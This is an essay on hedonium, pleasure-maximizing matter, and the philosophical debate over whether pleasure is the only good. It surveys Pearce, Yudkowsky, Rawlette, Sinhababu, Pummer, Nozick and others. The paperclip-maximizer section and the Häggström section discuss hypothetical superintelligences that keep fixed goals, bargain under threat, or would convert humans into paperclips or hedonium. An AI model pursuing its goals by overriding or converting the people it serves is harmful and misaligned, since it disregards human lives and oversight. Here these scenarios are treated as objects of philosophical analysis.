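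Suppose that raising a planet to quality *q* takes *q*² units of effort, and that reaching the planet takes *f* units. The pleasure per unit of effort is *q*/(*f* + *q*²), which is highest when *q* equals the square root of *f*. This is the earlier mind-size model with an exponent of one half and the effort of travel as the overhead. If a new planet takes 1 unit to reach, the robots should stop improving it at a quality of 1. If it takes 100 units, they should continue to a quality of 10.

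That is also why mediocrity may not last. Trammell adds that when time is limited, expansion brings diminishing returns, and the robots should generally optimise further. Once they have taken the nearby planets, the rest take longer to reach and leave less time to enjoy the results, so improving what they already have becomes the better option. A patient civilisation could also expand at full speed first and start making anything pleasant only after reaching the farthest galaxies it could.

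So a utilitarian universe might go through a long period of middling pleasures before it contained true hedonium. That would not make it more varied, because the robots could make the same middling pleasure on every planet.

### Bliss that can still think

Pearce's "gradients of intelligent bliss" would keep the ups and downs that the uniform bliss of utilitronium lacks, but even the low points could be better than the best moments of a human life today.

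The variation has a function, because a mind learns and chooses by responding differently to good and bad news. Pearce argues that direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres can't support intelligence, because it is equally rewarding whatever happens. He adds that orgasmic bliss isn't about anything. A creature in permanent ecstasy would neglect everything else, so he expects natural selection to work against it, while creatures whose bliss varies in degree could look after themselves and their part of the universe indefinitely. The looped proposal falls between these cases, since its joy is about something but the person can never act on it.

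Pearce takes the appeal of uniform bliss seriously. People rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or that they lose their sense of self during it, and he asks whether anyone would want a far more intense version to stop. The bored meditator might want it to stop. Pearce's question also concerns someone already in ecstasy, whose wish to continue may reflect how hard pleasure is to give up as much as its value.

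Classical utilitarians have to count every dip in pleasure as a loss, even if the lower state is still delightful. A mind that spends half its time at 100 and half at 90 averages 95, which is 5% short of permanent bliss. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, that loss is equivalent to leaving a billion of them empty, and all the thinking would use further resources. A classical utilitarian therefore needs gradients of bliss only while there is work that requires intelligence, and unconscious machines might do most of that work.

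Pearce is describing what classical utilitarianism implies, not his own ideal. He is a negative utilitarian, who thinks the task of ethics is to prevent suffering. Converting all accessible matter would include converting humans and other animals, so he suggests that classical utilitarians may be a greater threat to intelligent life than negative utilitarians, whose duties would end once nobody suffered. On the strict form of the negative view, a universe of uniform bliss, a universe of gradients and a universe of paperclips are equally good, because none of them contains any suffering.

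## A paperclip maximizer that understands pleasure

Hedonists often think that pleasure differs fundamentally from paperclips because anyone who feels it can tell that it is good. If so, hedonium isn't an arbitrary pattern that some utilitarians happen to like, and even a machine built to make paperclips might change its goal once it knew what bliss was like. Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ*, an introduction to the theory of rational choice by Luke Muehlhauser and a user called crazy88, published on LessWrong on 28 February 2013. *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014) collects Pearce's side of the argument.

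### Pearce and Yudkowsky

The FAQ's example of a rational agent was a woman called Jane, who chooses a hamburger. Pearce objected that Jane is irrational, because the cow's preference not to have its throat slit is far stronger than her preference for beef over a veggieburger. He argued that an ideally rational agent would weigh preferences by their strength, whoever has them. In his view, Jane discounts the cow's preference only because she can't feel it, which he compared to putting the Earth at the centre of the universe. Other readers replied that being rational means having true beliefs and achieving one's goals, whatever those goals are.

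Yudkowsky used the paperclip maximizer to argue that moral truths don't motivate every possible mind, though he agreed that moral claims can be true and that happiness is objectively important. A paperclip maximizer could know that it was making people miserable and exactly why they objected. It would still judge every action, including any proposed change to its goal, by the number of paperclips that resulted. Yudkowsky thought Pearce had mistaken a fact about his own brain for a fact about happiness. In Yudkowsky's account, bliss seems desirable in itself because that is how a human mind represents its own instruction to pursue it. When people imagine another mind fully understanding bliss, they imagine it receiving the same instruction.

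Pearce responded by describing how to make a human paperclip maximizer. Electrodes, conditioning and indoctrination could produce a man who valued paperclips above all else. But the paperclips would seem valuable to him, Pearce argued, only because of their links to his brain's pleasure and pain systems, and drugs that blocked those systems would cure him. If he were intelligent enough, he would realise this himself. Agony and pure bliss, by contrast, don't depend on any external object for their value. Pearce concluded that pleasure and pain reveal "the world's inbuilt metric of (dis)value", without which nothing could matter to anyone.

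Yudkowsky answered that he meant a different kind of agent, a machine that needs only an accurate model of each action's consequences and a rule for choosing the action with the highest expected number of paperclips. It has no feelings about paperclips for a drug to block. Anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible has to explain why a superintelligence couldn't calculate how many paperclips an action would produce, or why nobody could connect the result to a motor.

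Pearce then argued that a machine without feelings would lack knowledge of something fundamental about the world, so it wouldn't really be superintelligent. If it discovered what agony was like, it couldn't carry on as before, just as someone building a perpetual motion machine would stop once they understood the second law of thermodynamics. If it discovered bliss, it might even trade all its paperclips for more bliss.

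Yudkowsky replied that the machine could model a person's mind piece by piece and predict everything that person would ever do or write about happiness, without being happy itself. Pearce could define "understanding" so that nobody understands a feeling unless it moves them. But by that definition, Pearce didn't understand what it would be like to be a conscious paperclip maximizer, since he wasn't moved to make paperclips.

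### What the debate settles

Pearce is right only if a machine that knows about agony has to feel it, and a machine that feels it has to care when others do. Both steps are doubtful. Some readers suggested that a detailed enough simulation of a suffering person would itself suffer, and Yudkowsky thought this quite likely. But the part of the machine that suffered would have no control over its actions, so the machine would go on making paperclips.

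If the whole machine were in agony, it might well stop, but perhaps only to end its own agony. Psychopaths presumably know what pain feels like, and some of them hurt people anyway. Pearce thinks they are under the illusion that they are at the centre of the universe, which nearly everyone shares to some degree. He contrasts them with people who have mirror-touch synaesthesia and feel in their own bodies what they see happening to others. Such people, he says, couldn't run a slaughterhouse. That is plausible, but their sensitivity comes from how their brains are wired, and someone who wanted paperclips would have no reason to wire a machine that way.

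One of Pearce's examples also counts against him. To show that happiness is more than motivation, he pointed out that heroin is said to produce bliss without desire, and that drugs can separate liking something from wanting it. But if bliss can occur without desire, a machine could feel it and have no urge to make more.

Yudkowsky's response to the example is a problem for hedonium. He tentatively suggested that a mind with no desires, not even a preference for one thought over another, might be incapable of happiness. We might think it blissful only because we imagine its state in a mind like ours. If he is right, a reward circuit without the rest of a mind might feel nothing, which is the kind of failure Bostrom worried about.

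Yudkowsky has the stronger argument that an indifferent superintelligence is possible. But pleasure could be good even if some minds didn't care about it. He said so himself, and still considered a universe of happiness better than a universe of paperclips. He probably wasn't thinking of hedonium, since he wanted a future in which people are happy most of the time and distinguished it from one in which they are extremely happy all the time. As a teenager, he had read Pearce and accepted a duty to become as happy as possible as soon as possible. He gave up that duty when he decided that nothing in the universe imposed it and that he didn't want to be that happy.

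### Rawlette: pleasure is good by definition

Some philosophers defend the goodness of pleasure without claiming that it would move every mind. Pablo, in *Introspective hedonism*, an entry on the EA Forum, uses that name for the view that people can know the value of pleasure directly, by examining their own experience. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023), gives one of the most developed versions. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

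1. All pleasant experiences share a felt quality, and all unpleasant ones share the opposite quality.
2. "Intrinsically good", meaning good in itself rather than as a means to something else, means having that pleasant quality.
3. Everyone has reason to promote what is intrinsically good, whoever experiences it.
4. Therefore the best outcome is the one with the greatest balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, and this is an objective fact.

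To support the first premise, Rawlette cites research in which people rated very different pleasures, physical and mental, on a common scale and then tended to make the choices that gave them the highest total. For the second, she imagines a scientist listing every quality found in conscious experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, one quality would remain that the scientist could describe only as "good" or "positive". Without it, she thinks, we would have no idea what intrinsic goodness was. For the third, she argues that pain feels like a reason for anyone who can relieve it to do so, not just the sufferer.

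The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that no definition of this kind can be right, because "Is pleasure good?" seems a real question, whereas "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette replies that the first question seems open because "good" can also mean useful or good on balance. A torturer's pleasure is terrible on balance, because a disposition to enjoy cruelty does enormous harm, but she accepts that the pleasure is as good in itself as an equal pleasure taken in nursing an injured bird. She argues that nobody can coherently say "Pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way".

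Even if that sentence is incoherent, its incoherence shows only that pleasure must be good in some way. To show that "pleasant" and "intrinsically good" mean the same thing, Rawlette also needs "Friendship is good in itself" to be a misuse of words, and it doesn't sound like one. People who say it seem to disagree with hedonists about what is valuable, which they could hardly do if "intrinsically good" just meant "pleasant". In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith observes that Rawlette's argument depends almost entirely on this definition. Nobody learns what the word "good" means by feeling pleasure, however vividly.

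One of Rawlette's examples also helps explain Yudkowsky's machine. Leprosy destroys feeling in the hands and feet, so patients injure themselves without noticing. The surgeon Paul Brand developed gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned patients when they were doing damage. The patients understood the warnings but carried on. Brand's team then made the system cause real pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched it off. Rawlette concludes that the mind needs a signal of harm that is both felt and motivating. But the patients who ignored the warnings show that a mind can know about harm, even to itself, without being moved by it. And a paperclip maximizer that somehow acquired the ability to feel pain might switch that ability off, as patients switched off Brand's system.

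### Sinhababu: the only moral belief we can trust

Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, doesn't rely on a definition. He begins with an argument for giving up all moral beliefs and then makes a single exception. In simplified form:

1. Whenever people disagree about morality, at least one of them is wrong.
2. Moral disagreement is widespread, so moral error is too.
3. When error about a subject is widespread, we should keep only those beliefs about it that we formed by a reliable process.
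4. Introspection, meaning looking inward at what our experience is like, is reliable, and it shows us that pleasure is good.
5. No other reliable process shows us that anything is good.
6. Therefore our only moral beliefs should be that pleasure is good and whatever follows from that.

Sinhababu illustrates how deep moral disagreement goes with a scene near the end of the *Odyssey*. Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. We think the ancient Greeks were badly wrong about this, and many other societies have made equally serious mistakes. Since we form our moral beliefs in much the same way, through intuition and emotion, we have reason to distrust them. Sinhababu compares our position to that of someone in the twelfth century who had heard many cultures' accounts of how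 the universe began. That person should have believed none of them until astronomers found a better method.

He thinks introspection is such a method. Just as someone looking at a lemon can notice that their experience of yellow is bright, someone enjoying a meal can notice that their pleasure is good. He occasionally doubts this, but eating or drinking something pleasant convinces him again.

If Sinhababu is right, he can answer critics who compare hedonium with paperclips. Their belief that friendship is good in itself comes from the same unreliable intuitions that led the Greeks to approve of Telemachus. They have no better evidence for it than a paperclip enthusiast would have for the value of paperclips, whereas anyone can check the hedonist's evidence.

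But the argument doesn't show that friendship is worthless. Sinhababu says that we should "doubt rather than reject" goods other than pleasure. Someone who took that advice would have a reason not to convert the universe into hedonium, because doing so might irreversibly destroy other things of value.

*Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, his shorter statement of the case, goes further and concludes that pleasure is "probably the only good thing". In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, Sinhababu identifies pleasure with goodness. The argument from reliability gives little support to the claim that only pleasure is good. By Sinhababu's own account, introspection detects only the qualities of experiences, so it would find no value in friendship, knowledge or achievement even if all three were good.

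### From "good" to "only good"

Lukas Gloor, who has written essays against moral realism (the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks), argues that "pleasure is good" can mean two different things. The modest claim is that pleasure is unobjectionable in itself and that people often come to want it, which hardly anyone denies. The ambitious claim is that everyone should try to maximize pleasure: more is always better, failing to value even one pleasure is a mistake, and no experience without pleasure is worth having for its own sake. Gloor thinks hedonists rely on the obvious truth of the modest claim to make the ambitious one seem obvious too, even though introspection can reveal how pleasure feels but not how people should treat it in every part of their lives.

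He offers himself as a counterexample. If he could earn millions of years of happiness through hard work, and only his own life were at stake, he would choose a short and easy life. He works hard for other people and for relationships that mean something to him. He doesn't think pleasure feels different to hedonists than it does to him. They could reply that he is wrong about what is good for him, but they would then need evidence besides how pleasure feels, because he has felt it too.

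Gloor also objects that Sinhababu assumes moral realism, the view that moral facts are objective. Sinhababu makes this assumption openly. But if people's values depend partly on what they choose to live for, two people can disagree about values without either being mistaken, and the first premise fails. Gloor suspects that hedonism appeals to some people mainly because they want a theory simple enough for everyone to agree on, and he sees no reason to expect such a theory unless moral realism is true.

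Carlsmith doubts that introspection supports even the claim that pleasure is good. He imagines a nihilist, someone who thinks nothing matters, who agrees that pleasure feels good and that nobody could be wrong about how it feels. The nihilist adds that "it feels good" describes an experience, whereas "it is good" means that people have reason to promote it. Sinhababu's comparison with the lemon doesn't help, because brightness is part of what an experience is like, and the dispute is over whether a reason to promote something can be too.

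Carlsmith isn't a hedonist, but he doesn't look down on pleasure, or even on hedonium. He thinks people are foolish to picture hedonium as a twitching rat on a heroin drip. If they could feel it, he writes, it might seem to them "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love".

A reader of Gloor's essay proposed a way to argue from the claim that pleasure is good to the claim that it is the only good. The reader's test for whether something is good in itself was to imagine that nothing else exists and ask whether it would matter. The reader argued that friendship and true belief would be worthless in a world where nobody feels anything, so neither is good in itself. Another reader objected that feeling might be necessary for value without being the only thing that has value. Gloor replied that some goods may be valuable only under certain conditions. Friendship, for example,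 might add value to a world, but only if the friends can feel. He suggested that pleasure could also be valuable only conditionally, to the extent that someone cares about it.

A hedonium universe is almost exactly what the reader asks us to imagine, pleasure with nothing else. Anyone who thinks it would matter has to reject only the claim of no value, because hedonium would then be better than paperclips. They can still accept the claim of lost value, since love and knowledge can be good in themselves too, and a universe that contained only pleasure might have lost most of the value that was possible. To refute that claim as well, a hedonist has to show that nothing besides pleasure is good, or at least that other goods are worth little by comparison. Even showing this would not refute the claim of like conduct.

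Those who think pleasure is good only when accompanied by other things can still hold that hedonium is worth nothing. But they have to disagree with Rawlette and Sinhababu about pleasure itself, rather than just claim that there are other goods too.

Pearce doesn't think the goodness of pleasure would justify hedonium either. In an interview with Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he calls his own suffering "self-intimatingly bad", meaning that to feel it is to know it is bad. He admits that pleasure then seems good in the same way, and that this seriously challenges his negative utilitarianism. He answers with Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the torment of one child. Pearce would refuse to live there, however happy everyone else was. But hedonium contains no tormented child, so the story doesn't explain why bliss that required no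 suffering would fail to be good.

### A superintelligence that does what is right

Suppose Pearce is right that a superintelligence would come to see the value of pleasure and act on it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers what would happen next. He replies to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that a machine clever enough to turn the world into paperclips would also be clever enough to realise it shouldn't.

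Like Yudkowsky, Häggström mainly answers that the machine would usually keep its old goal, because it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it led to. He describes an exception in which a stronger AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds. The stronger AI promises the machine a protected mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it adopts the ecosystem goal instead. The machine agrees because the deal leads to more paperclips.

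Häggström admits that this answer assumes a machine can keep a goal whatever the moral truth is. If that assumption is false, Müller and Cannon could be right, but three things would have to be true: an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any agent who discovers it will act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. If it does, intelligent machines won't turn the world into paperclips unless morality requires it.

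If hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality, persuading a paperclip maximizer to do the right thing would not save people. The machine would turn them into hedonium instead of paperclips, because the matter in their brains could produce far more pleasure in that form. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Pearce doubted that a superintelligence with a full understanding of feeling would turn humans into paperclips, but he couldn't rule out that it would turn them into utilitronium.

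If hedonistic utilitarianism is true but knowing this wouldn't move a machine to act on it, people might be able to give a superintelligence whatever values they liked. Häggström thinks they would then face a momentous dilemma between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. If they chose humanity, they would be behaving much like the machine Yudkowsky described, because they would know which outcome was better and still prefer another.

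## A life of bliss facing a blank wall

One defender of hedonium argues that people already want it, so there is no conflict between what they want and what is best for the universe. On this view, people recoil from hedonium only because they confuse what they value with things that usually accompany it. The argument doesn't appeal to moral facts, so it depends on the reader's own preferences.

The defender compares the confusion to a mistake about money. Jack may take either a large pile of $1 bills or a smaller pile of $100 bills, but he can't read the bills from where he stands. He wants as much money as possible, so he picks the large pile. If he came from a country that printed only $1 bills, he might not even understand someone who told him the smaller pile was worth more.

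### Variety, humanity and the wall

The defender thinks people make the same mistake about variety. Suppose you could spend ten seconds on a beach, or five seconds there and five at a waterfall, and every second would feel equally good. Many people would add the waterfall. The defender suspects they are imagining extra excitement from the change of scene, although any such excitement is already included in how good each second feels. To correct for this, we can imagine losing our memory every second, so that nothing feels new. The two options should then seem equally good.

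The main comparison applies this to a whole lifetime. One person has an ordinary middle-class American life, fairly happy and full of different experiences. Another lives just as long but only sits in a chair staring at a blank wall, feeling the greatest possible bliss at every moment. The defender thinks we should prefer the life at the wall, leaving aside their effects on other people.

People may also confuse being human with being conscious. If our descendants evolved over a million years into a smarter and happier species, we would presumably still care about them. So it shouldn't matter whether the person at the wall is human. The defender concludes that it also shouldn't matter whether the bliss belongs to one of countless simulated minds tiling the universe.

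The diagnosis is plausible for ten seconds on a beach but much less plausible for a lifetime. Amnesia removes novelty, but it also makes it impossible to follow a conversation or recognise a friend. Someone who stops caring about variety under those conditions may think that variety is worth little to a mind that can't remember it. Besides having no change of scenery, the person at the wall has no friends and learns nothing. The new species example has a similar weakness, because its members presumably have friends and plans. The example shows that species doesn't matter, which Yudkowsky accepts, but not that consciousness is all that matters.

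The wall has one advantage over the pill that gives people joy about discoveries they never made, because it deceives nobody. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, similarly separates deception from monotony. He imagines a three-year-old who enters a machine that can give her any experience she likes, and chooses two years of eating chocolate cake. At five she comes out and chooses the same again. Kraut thinks something has gone wrong because her experience is so narrow, not because it is an illusion. He thinks a child who tasted real cake day and night without getting sick would be just as badly off.

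Jack would change his mind as soon as he could read the bills. The defender predicts that readers will likewise come to prefer the life of bliss facing the wall once they have cleared up all their confusions. But if a reader still prefers the ordinary life, the defender can always blame a confusion nobody has identified yet, so it is hard to see what reaction could count against the prediction.

### What the definition of valence assumes

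The defender considers the life at the wall fulfilling almost by definition. Valence usually means how good or bad an experience feels, but the defender defines it by preference. One moment of your life has a higher valence than another if you would rather relive it. If every instant at the wall has the highest possible valence, then you would prefer any of them to any instant of an ordinary life.

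The most blissful moments may not have the highest valence. A parent might rather relive an exhausting first night with a newborn than a much more pleasant afternoon in the sun. If valence means how preferable an experience is, that night has a higher valence than the afternoon, and the defender still has to show that anyone would rate a moment facing a blank wall highest. If valence means how good an experience feels, the blissful moment at the wall easily rates highest, but the defender then has to show that people prefer whatever feels best. The argument seems to work only because it switches between these meanings.

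We also can't add up the value of moments from a ranking alone. Suppose you prefer moment C to moment B, and B to A. Scoring A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3 fits those preferences, but so does scoring them as 1, 2 and 10. With the first scores, two Bs are worth as much as an A and a C, because both pairs total 4. With the second, the two Bs still total 4, but the A and C total 11. "The greatest total valence" has no definite meaning until we know how large the gaps between moments are.

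Duration could provide a measure of intensity. The philosopher Roger Crisp (1997), in a guide to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, observes that if you value a one-minute pleasure as much as a two-minute one, we can call the shorter pleasure twice as intense. But this assumes that the second minute of a pleasure is worth as much as the first, which someone who objects to a lifetime at the wall might deny.

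The defender has a separate argument that the value of a scenario must be the sum of the valence of its moments. People who prefer one scenario to another must be responding to some difference between them. A complete description of reality could consist entirely of conscious experiences, much as biology and chemistry can each describe the same cell. The defender infers that how experiences relate to one another can't matter, because that would require something beyond the experiences themselves.

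The conclusion doesn't follow, even if we accept both premises. Whether two experiences are alike is a fact about those experiences. The beach-and-waterfall scenario contains two kinds of experience and the beach alone contains one, so people who value variety can point to a difference. The same is true of love. If a couple love each other, both partners have feelings, but if one is a mindless simulation, only the other does. MacAskill's Saturation View also gives value only to experiences, yet it favours variety. To rule such views out, the defender has to assume that each experience counts separately, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

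Idealists, who think reality is fundamentally mental, have disagreed about whether their view supports hedonism. Sprigge (2000) saw a "clear logical path" from idealism to hedonism. McTaggart believed that only persons and their experiences exist, but he didn't become a hedonist. In *The Individualism of Value* (1908), he argued that the goodness in the universe is a "mere aggregate" of separate values, as the defender needs. But he counted several goods in that total, and love above all.

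Kraut isn't a hedonist either, although he thinks everything good for a person is an experience. He thinks someone excited about hearing a new orchestra would be deeply disappointed to receive all the pleasure of the concert without the sound. In his view, the sound, thoughts and emotions together make the experience good, and pleasure is only one ingredient.

### Two oysters

McTaggart's example of an oyster-like life also depends on adding up moments, but here extra time makes up for weak pleasure. He compares it with a human life that lasts a million years and is full of love and knowledge, and the oyster-like life is still a million times better. McTaggart knew that some moralists would find this kind of conclusion repugnant, but he saw no reason to think their repugnance was right.

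According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart*, he thought a certain amount of love was worth more than any amount of any other good. More pleasure would always add some value, but the total could never reach the value of that much love. The oyster's life can therefore surpass the human's only if the human's million years contain less than that amount of love. McTaggart could accept that the oyster surpasses such a human and still reject hedonium, because a universe of loveless bliss, however large, would be worth less than a civilisation with enough love in it.

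Crisp asks you to imagine that you are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's as long as you like. The oyster's pleasure doesn't fade with repetition, so if an hour as Haydn contained a million times as much pleasure as an hour as the oyster, the oyster's total would equal Haydn's after 77 million years.

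Crisp concludes that you should choose the oyster if pleasures differ in value only by duration and intensity, as the early utilitarian Jeremy Bentham thought. *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32: Be An Eternal Oyster* recommends that choice in its title. Many people would refuse, and Crisp explains how Mill could support them while remaining a hedonist. Mill thought some pleasures were so much better in kind that no quantity of a lower pleasure could match them. On this view, conducting a symphony when Oxford gave him a degree might have been worth more to Haydn than any number of years as an oyster.

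Crisp defends the consistency of Mill's view but finds a puzzle in it. If we arrange pleasures from the simplest to the most sophisticated, there must be a point where a small change makes an infinitely large difference. In 1997 he also rejected hedonism as "too narrow", because he thought many things besides enjoyment make our lives better. He later became more sympathetic, and in *Hedonism reconsidered* (2006) he defends the theory against the old complaint that it is a philosophy for swine.

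Kraut, who rejects McTaggart's conclusion, considers four ways to avoid it:

- The oyster has no idea of itself as lasting through time, so its pleasures never add up to a better life.
- After a while, further pleasure stops being good for it.
- Further pleasure always adds something, but less and less, so the total never passes a certain limit.
- Some human goods belong to a higher order, and enough of them is better than any amount of the oyster's pleasure.

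Kraut prefers the last of these. He says that a student who writes a great many C papers is a worse student than one who writes fewer A papers. He thinks the ranking needs no explanation because our experience of the best human goods makes it self-evident.

Limits on what pleasure can add to one life are a weak objection to hedonium, because a civilisation could keep creating new minds, each feeling bliss for the first time. Kraut's appeal to experience also works better against the oyster than against the wall. He knows what a mildly pleasant taste is like and can compare it with the best moments of his life. Mill similarly proposed asking people who had experienced both pleasures. But nobody has felt the greatest possible bliss, so nobody can compare it with friendship. Someone could reject the oyster's life because its pleasure is so faint and still choose the life of bliss facing the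 wall.

### Reasons to distrust the reaction

Some hedonists argue that we shouldn't put much trust in our reactions to any of these cases. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek discusses Haydn and the oyster in *O dwóch zarzutach przeciwko hedonizmowi* ("On two objections to hedonism"). She and Peter Singer had already argued in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) that pleasure is the only thing we should ultimately aim for. Rowland includes them among the philosophers who attribute people's dislike of experience machines to a preference for the status quo. That bias could also affect the choice between the wall and an ordinary life, since the ordinary life resembles the reader's own. It explains the choice of Haydn less convincingly, because a soul waiting in heaven has no existing life to favor.

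In his doctoral dissertation, *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, Rosenqvist (2020) argues that people sometimes imagine a different case from the one a philosopher has described, and judge that case without realising it. Readers could easily make this mistake with the blank wall. They can easily picture the chair and the bare plaster, but not a bliss that nobody has ever felt, so they may be judging a lifetime of tedium. Rosenqvist also argues that using the right kind of sensory imagination makes our moral intuitions more trustworthy, and suggests that it makes utilitarianism more plausible.

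Sensory imagination may favour hedonism for the wrong reason, though. We can imagine a pleasure partly by feeling a little of it, but we can't imagine the difference between a true friend and a perfect impostor this way, because they would look and sound the same. If we judge cases by how they would feel from the inside, we will tend to overlook anything that doesn't affect that feeling, even if it matters.

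Rawlette (2010) thinks our feelings don't always respond to what a thought experiment stipulates, so we should fill in the concrete details. She also argues that people may get more pleasure in the real world if they value things such as friendship for their own sake. In that case, hedonism implies that they should, and people who did would dislike the idea of a blissful life facing a wall even if hedonism were true. *Contra hard moral anti-realism* goes further and claims that all our values other than good experience began as rules of thumb for getting better experiences. It offers to bet $2,000 against $1 that if you were waterboarded, you would want it to stop within three minutes.

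Critics of hedonium would decline the bet too, since they agree that agony is bad. Rawlette's argument is more of a challenge to them, because if people would dislike the wall whether or not hedonism is true, their dislike is weak evidence against hedonism. But this gives no reason to think that only pleasure is good.

A critic can also debunk the belief that pleasure is good, since evolution gave us pleasure too. Seeking pleasure could be one more rule of thumb that we have mistaken for a goal. Jack's mistake fits this possibility just as well. Perhaps pleasure is like the size of the pile, and we confuse it with the value of the lives in which we usually find it.

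Sinhababu could answer that we know pleasure is good by introspection, not by an intuition that evolution might have distorted. The defender of the wall can't use that answer, because the defender's case is about what people want and doesn't assume there are moral facts. But a want doesn't go away just because its origin has been explained. Parents who learn why evolution favoured love for children don't usually love theirs any less.

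### Full of friendship and always in pain

Critics who trust their intuitions about the wall should also consider cases that favour hedonism. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) describes lives with a great deal of knowledge, friendship and freedom, but with no pleasure and with severe pain at every moment. He finds it hard to deny that there is a limit to how good such a life can be, however much knowledge and friendship we add. This limit is easy for hedonists to accept but harder for pluralists, such as objective list theorists.

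A pluralist could say that the limit applies only to lives with at least a certain amount of pain. But two lives could be exactly alike except that one has slightly more pain, which puts it over that threshold. If both people then gained the same enormous amount of friendship and knowledge, the life below the threshold would become enormously better than the other. Pummer calls this "hypersensitivity" and considers it implausible. Calling the threshold vague helps only on some theories of vagueness.

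Alternatively, the pluralist could limit how much the other goods can add to any life. In Pummer's example, they can never add more than 1,000 points. Five units of these goods add 300 points and 200 units add 999, a difference of 699. But 500 units already add 999.99 points, and increasing them to 20 million adds only another 0.009. Pummer finds it strange that a small difference in friendship and knowledge could matter so much in one comparison while a vast difference hardly matters in another.

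He suggests that problems like these might lead us back to simple theories of well-being, and probably to hedonism, which he calls "the big crunch". He doesn't claim to have shown that hedonism is true. A similar argument might start from a life with every good except rationality and support the view that only rationality is good. Pluralists can also deny that a life of pain has any such limit.

The oyster creates the same difficulty for hedonists. Many people think there is a limit to how good a life of faint pleasure can be, however long it lasts. To accept that, a hedonist needs either a threshold of intensity, which leads to the jump that puzzled Crisp, or a limit on the value of duration. Pummer thinks hedonists can reasonably reject the intuition instead, because it is more obvious that a pleasure is better if it lasts longer.

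Critics of hedonium have a similar choice if they think bliss without friendship can't be worth more than a certain amount. Suppose they multiply pleasure by friendship and put no ceiling on either. A billion units of pleasure with no friendship are then worth nothing, as paperclips are. With 0.001 units of friendship, the same pleasure is worth a million, so a trace of friendship makes an enormous difference, much as the drop of pain did in Pummer's example.

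The critics can avoid this by limiting how much pleasure alone can contribute. They then have to accept that filling billions of galaxies with bliss might be hardly better than filling one. Many of them won't mind, since they never thought the extra galaxies added much. But unless the limit is zero, they also have to accept that hedonium is better than paperclips.

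## What people choose when offered an experience machine

Critics often say that a hedonium universe would be worth little or nothing by most human values. Whether they are right depends partly on what people value, which researchers have tried to find out by asking them. Most of the experiments adapt a case that the philosopher Robert Nozick devised to show that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

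### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine* (1974), Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experience you want. You seem to be making a friend or writing a great novel, while your body floats in a tank and electrodes stimulate your brain. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. Inside the tank you believe everything is really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

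Nozick expected people to refuse, and he gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. And many want contact with something deeper than a world other people have constructed. In a 1989 version, the machine runs for the rest of your life. Nozick added that the illusion would still be objectionable if everyone you cared about shared it, though perhaps less so.

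The machine takes away much less than hedonium would. Its user survives as a person with a varied life and what seem to be friends, and loses only contact with reality. So we can't infer someone's view of hedonium directly from their answer to Nozick's question. They might refuse the machine because it would deceive them, which hedonium wouldn't do, or accept it for the adventures and company, which hedonium wouldn't provide.

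Nozick discusses something closer to hedonium when he describes moments of such exuberance that we want to leap or run. He doubts that we want our lives to consist "wholly and only of them", because love, understanding and being moved by a tragedy are also valuable and feel different. He also thinks most people would prefer a life that gets steadily happier to one that gets steadily less happy, even if the second contained slightly more happiness in total. Uniform bliss doesn't get happier over time. But he allows that a vastly greater total might change the choice, so he isn't claiming that happiness counts for little.

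### People who are already in the machine

People might refuse the machine because they value reality, or because they don't want to give up the life they have. The second reason may reflect status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013) describes two examples of this bias in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*. In one, researchers randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar, then let them swap. If the students had chosen by taste alone, about half should have swapped, but only about 10% did. In the other, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group had a reliable, expensive supply and the other a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60% of each group preferred the combination labelled as their current one, and only 6% wanted what the other group had.

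In Nozick's case, reality is also the status quo, so we can't tell from a refusal which of the two people care about. A reversal test separates them by making the machine the status quo. People should then choose to leave the machine if they value reality, and to stay if they mainly want to keep their current lives.

Felipe De Brigard ran such a test, published in 2010. He asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine that a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to their door and explains that their whole life has been a computer program. In the version quoted by the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), the operators apologise for mistakenly putting the student in the machine instead of somebody else. The students can return to their real lives, or stay and have the conversation erased from their memories.

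De Brigard gave each of three versions to 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives. Only 13% did so when told they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

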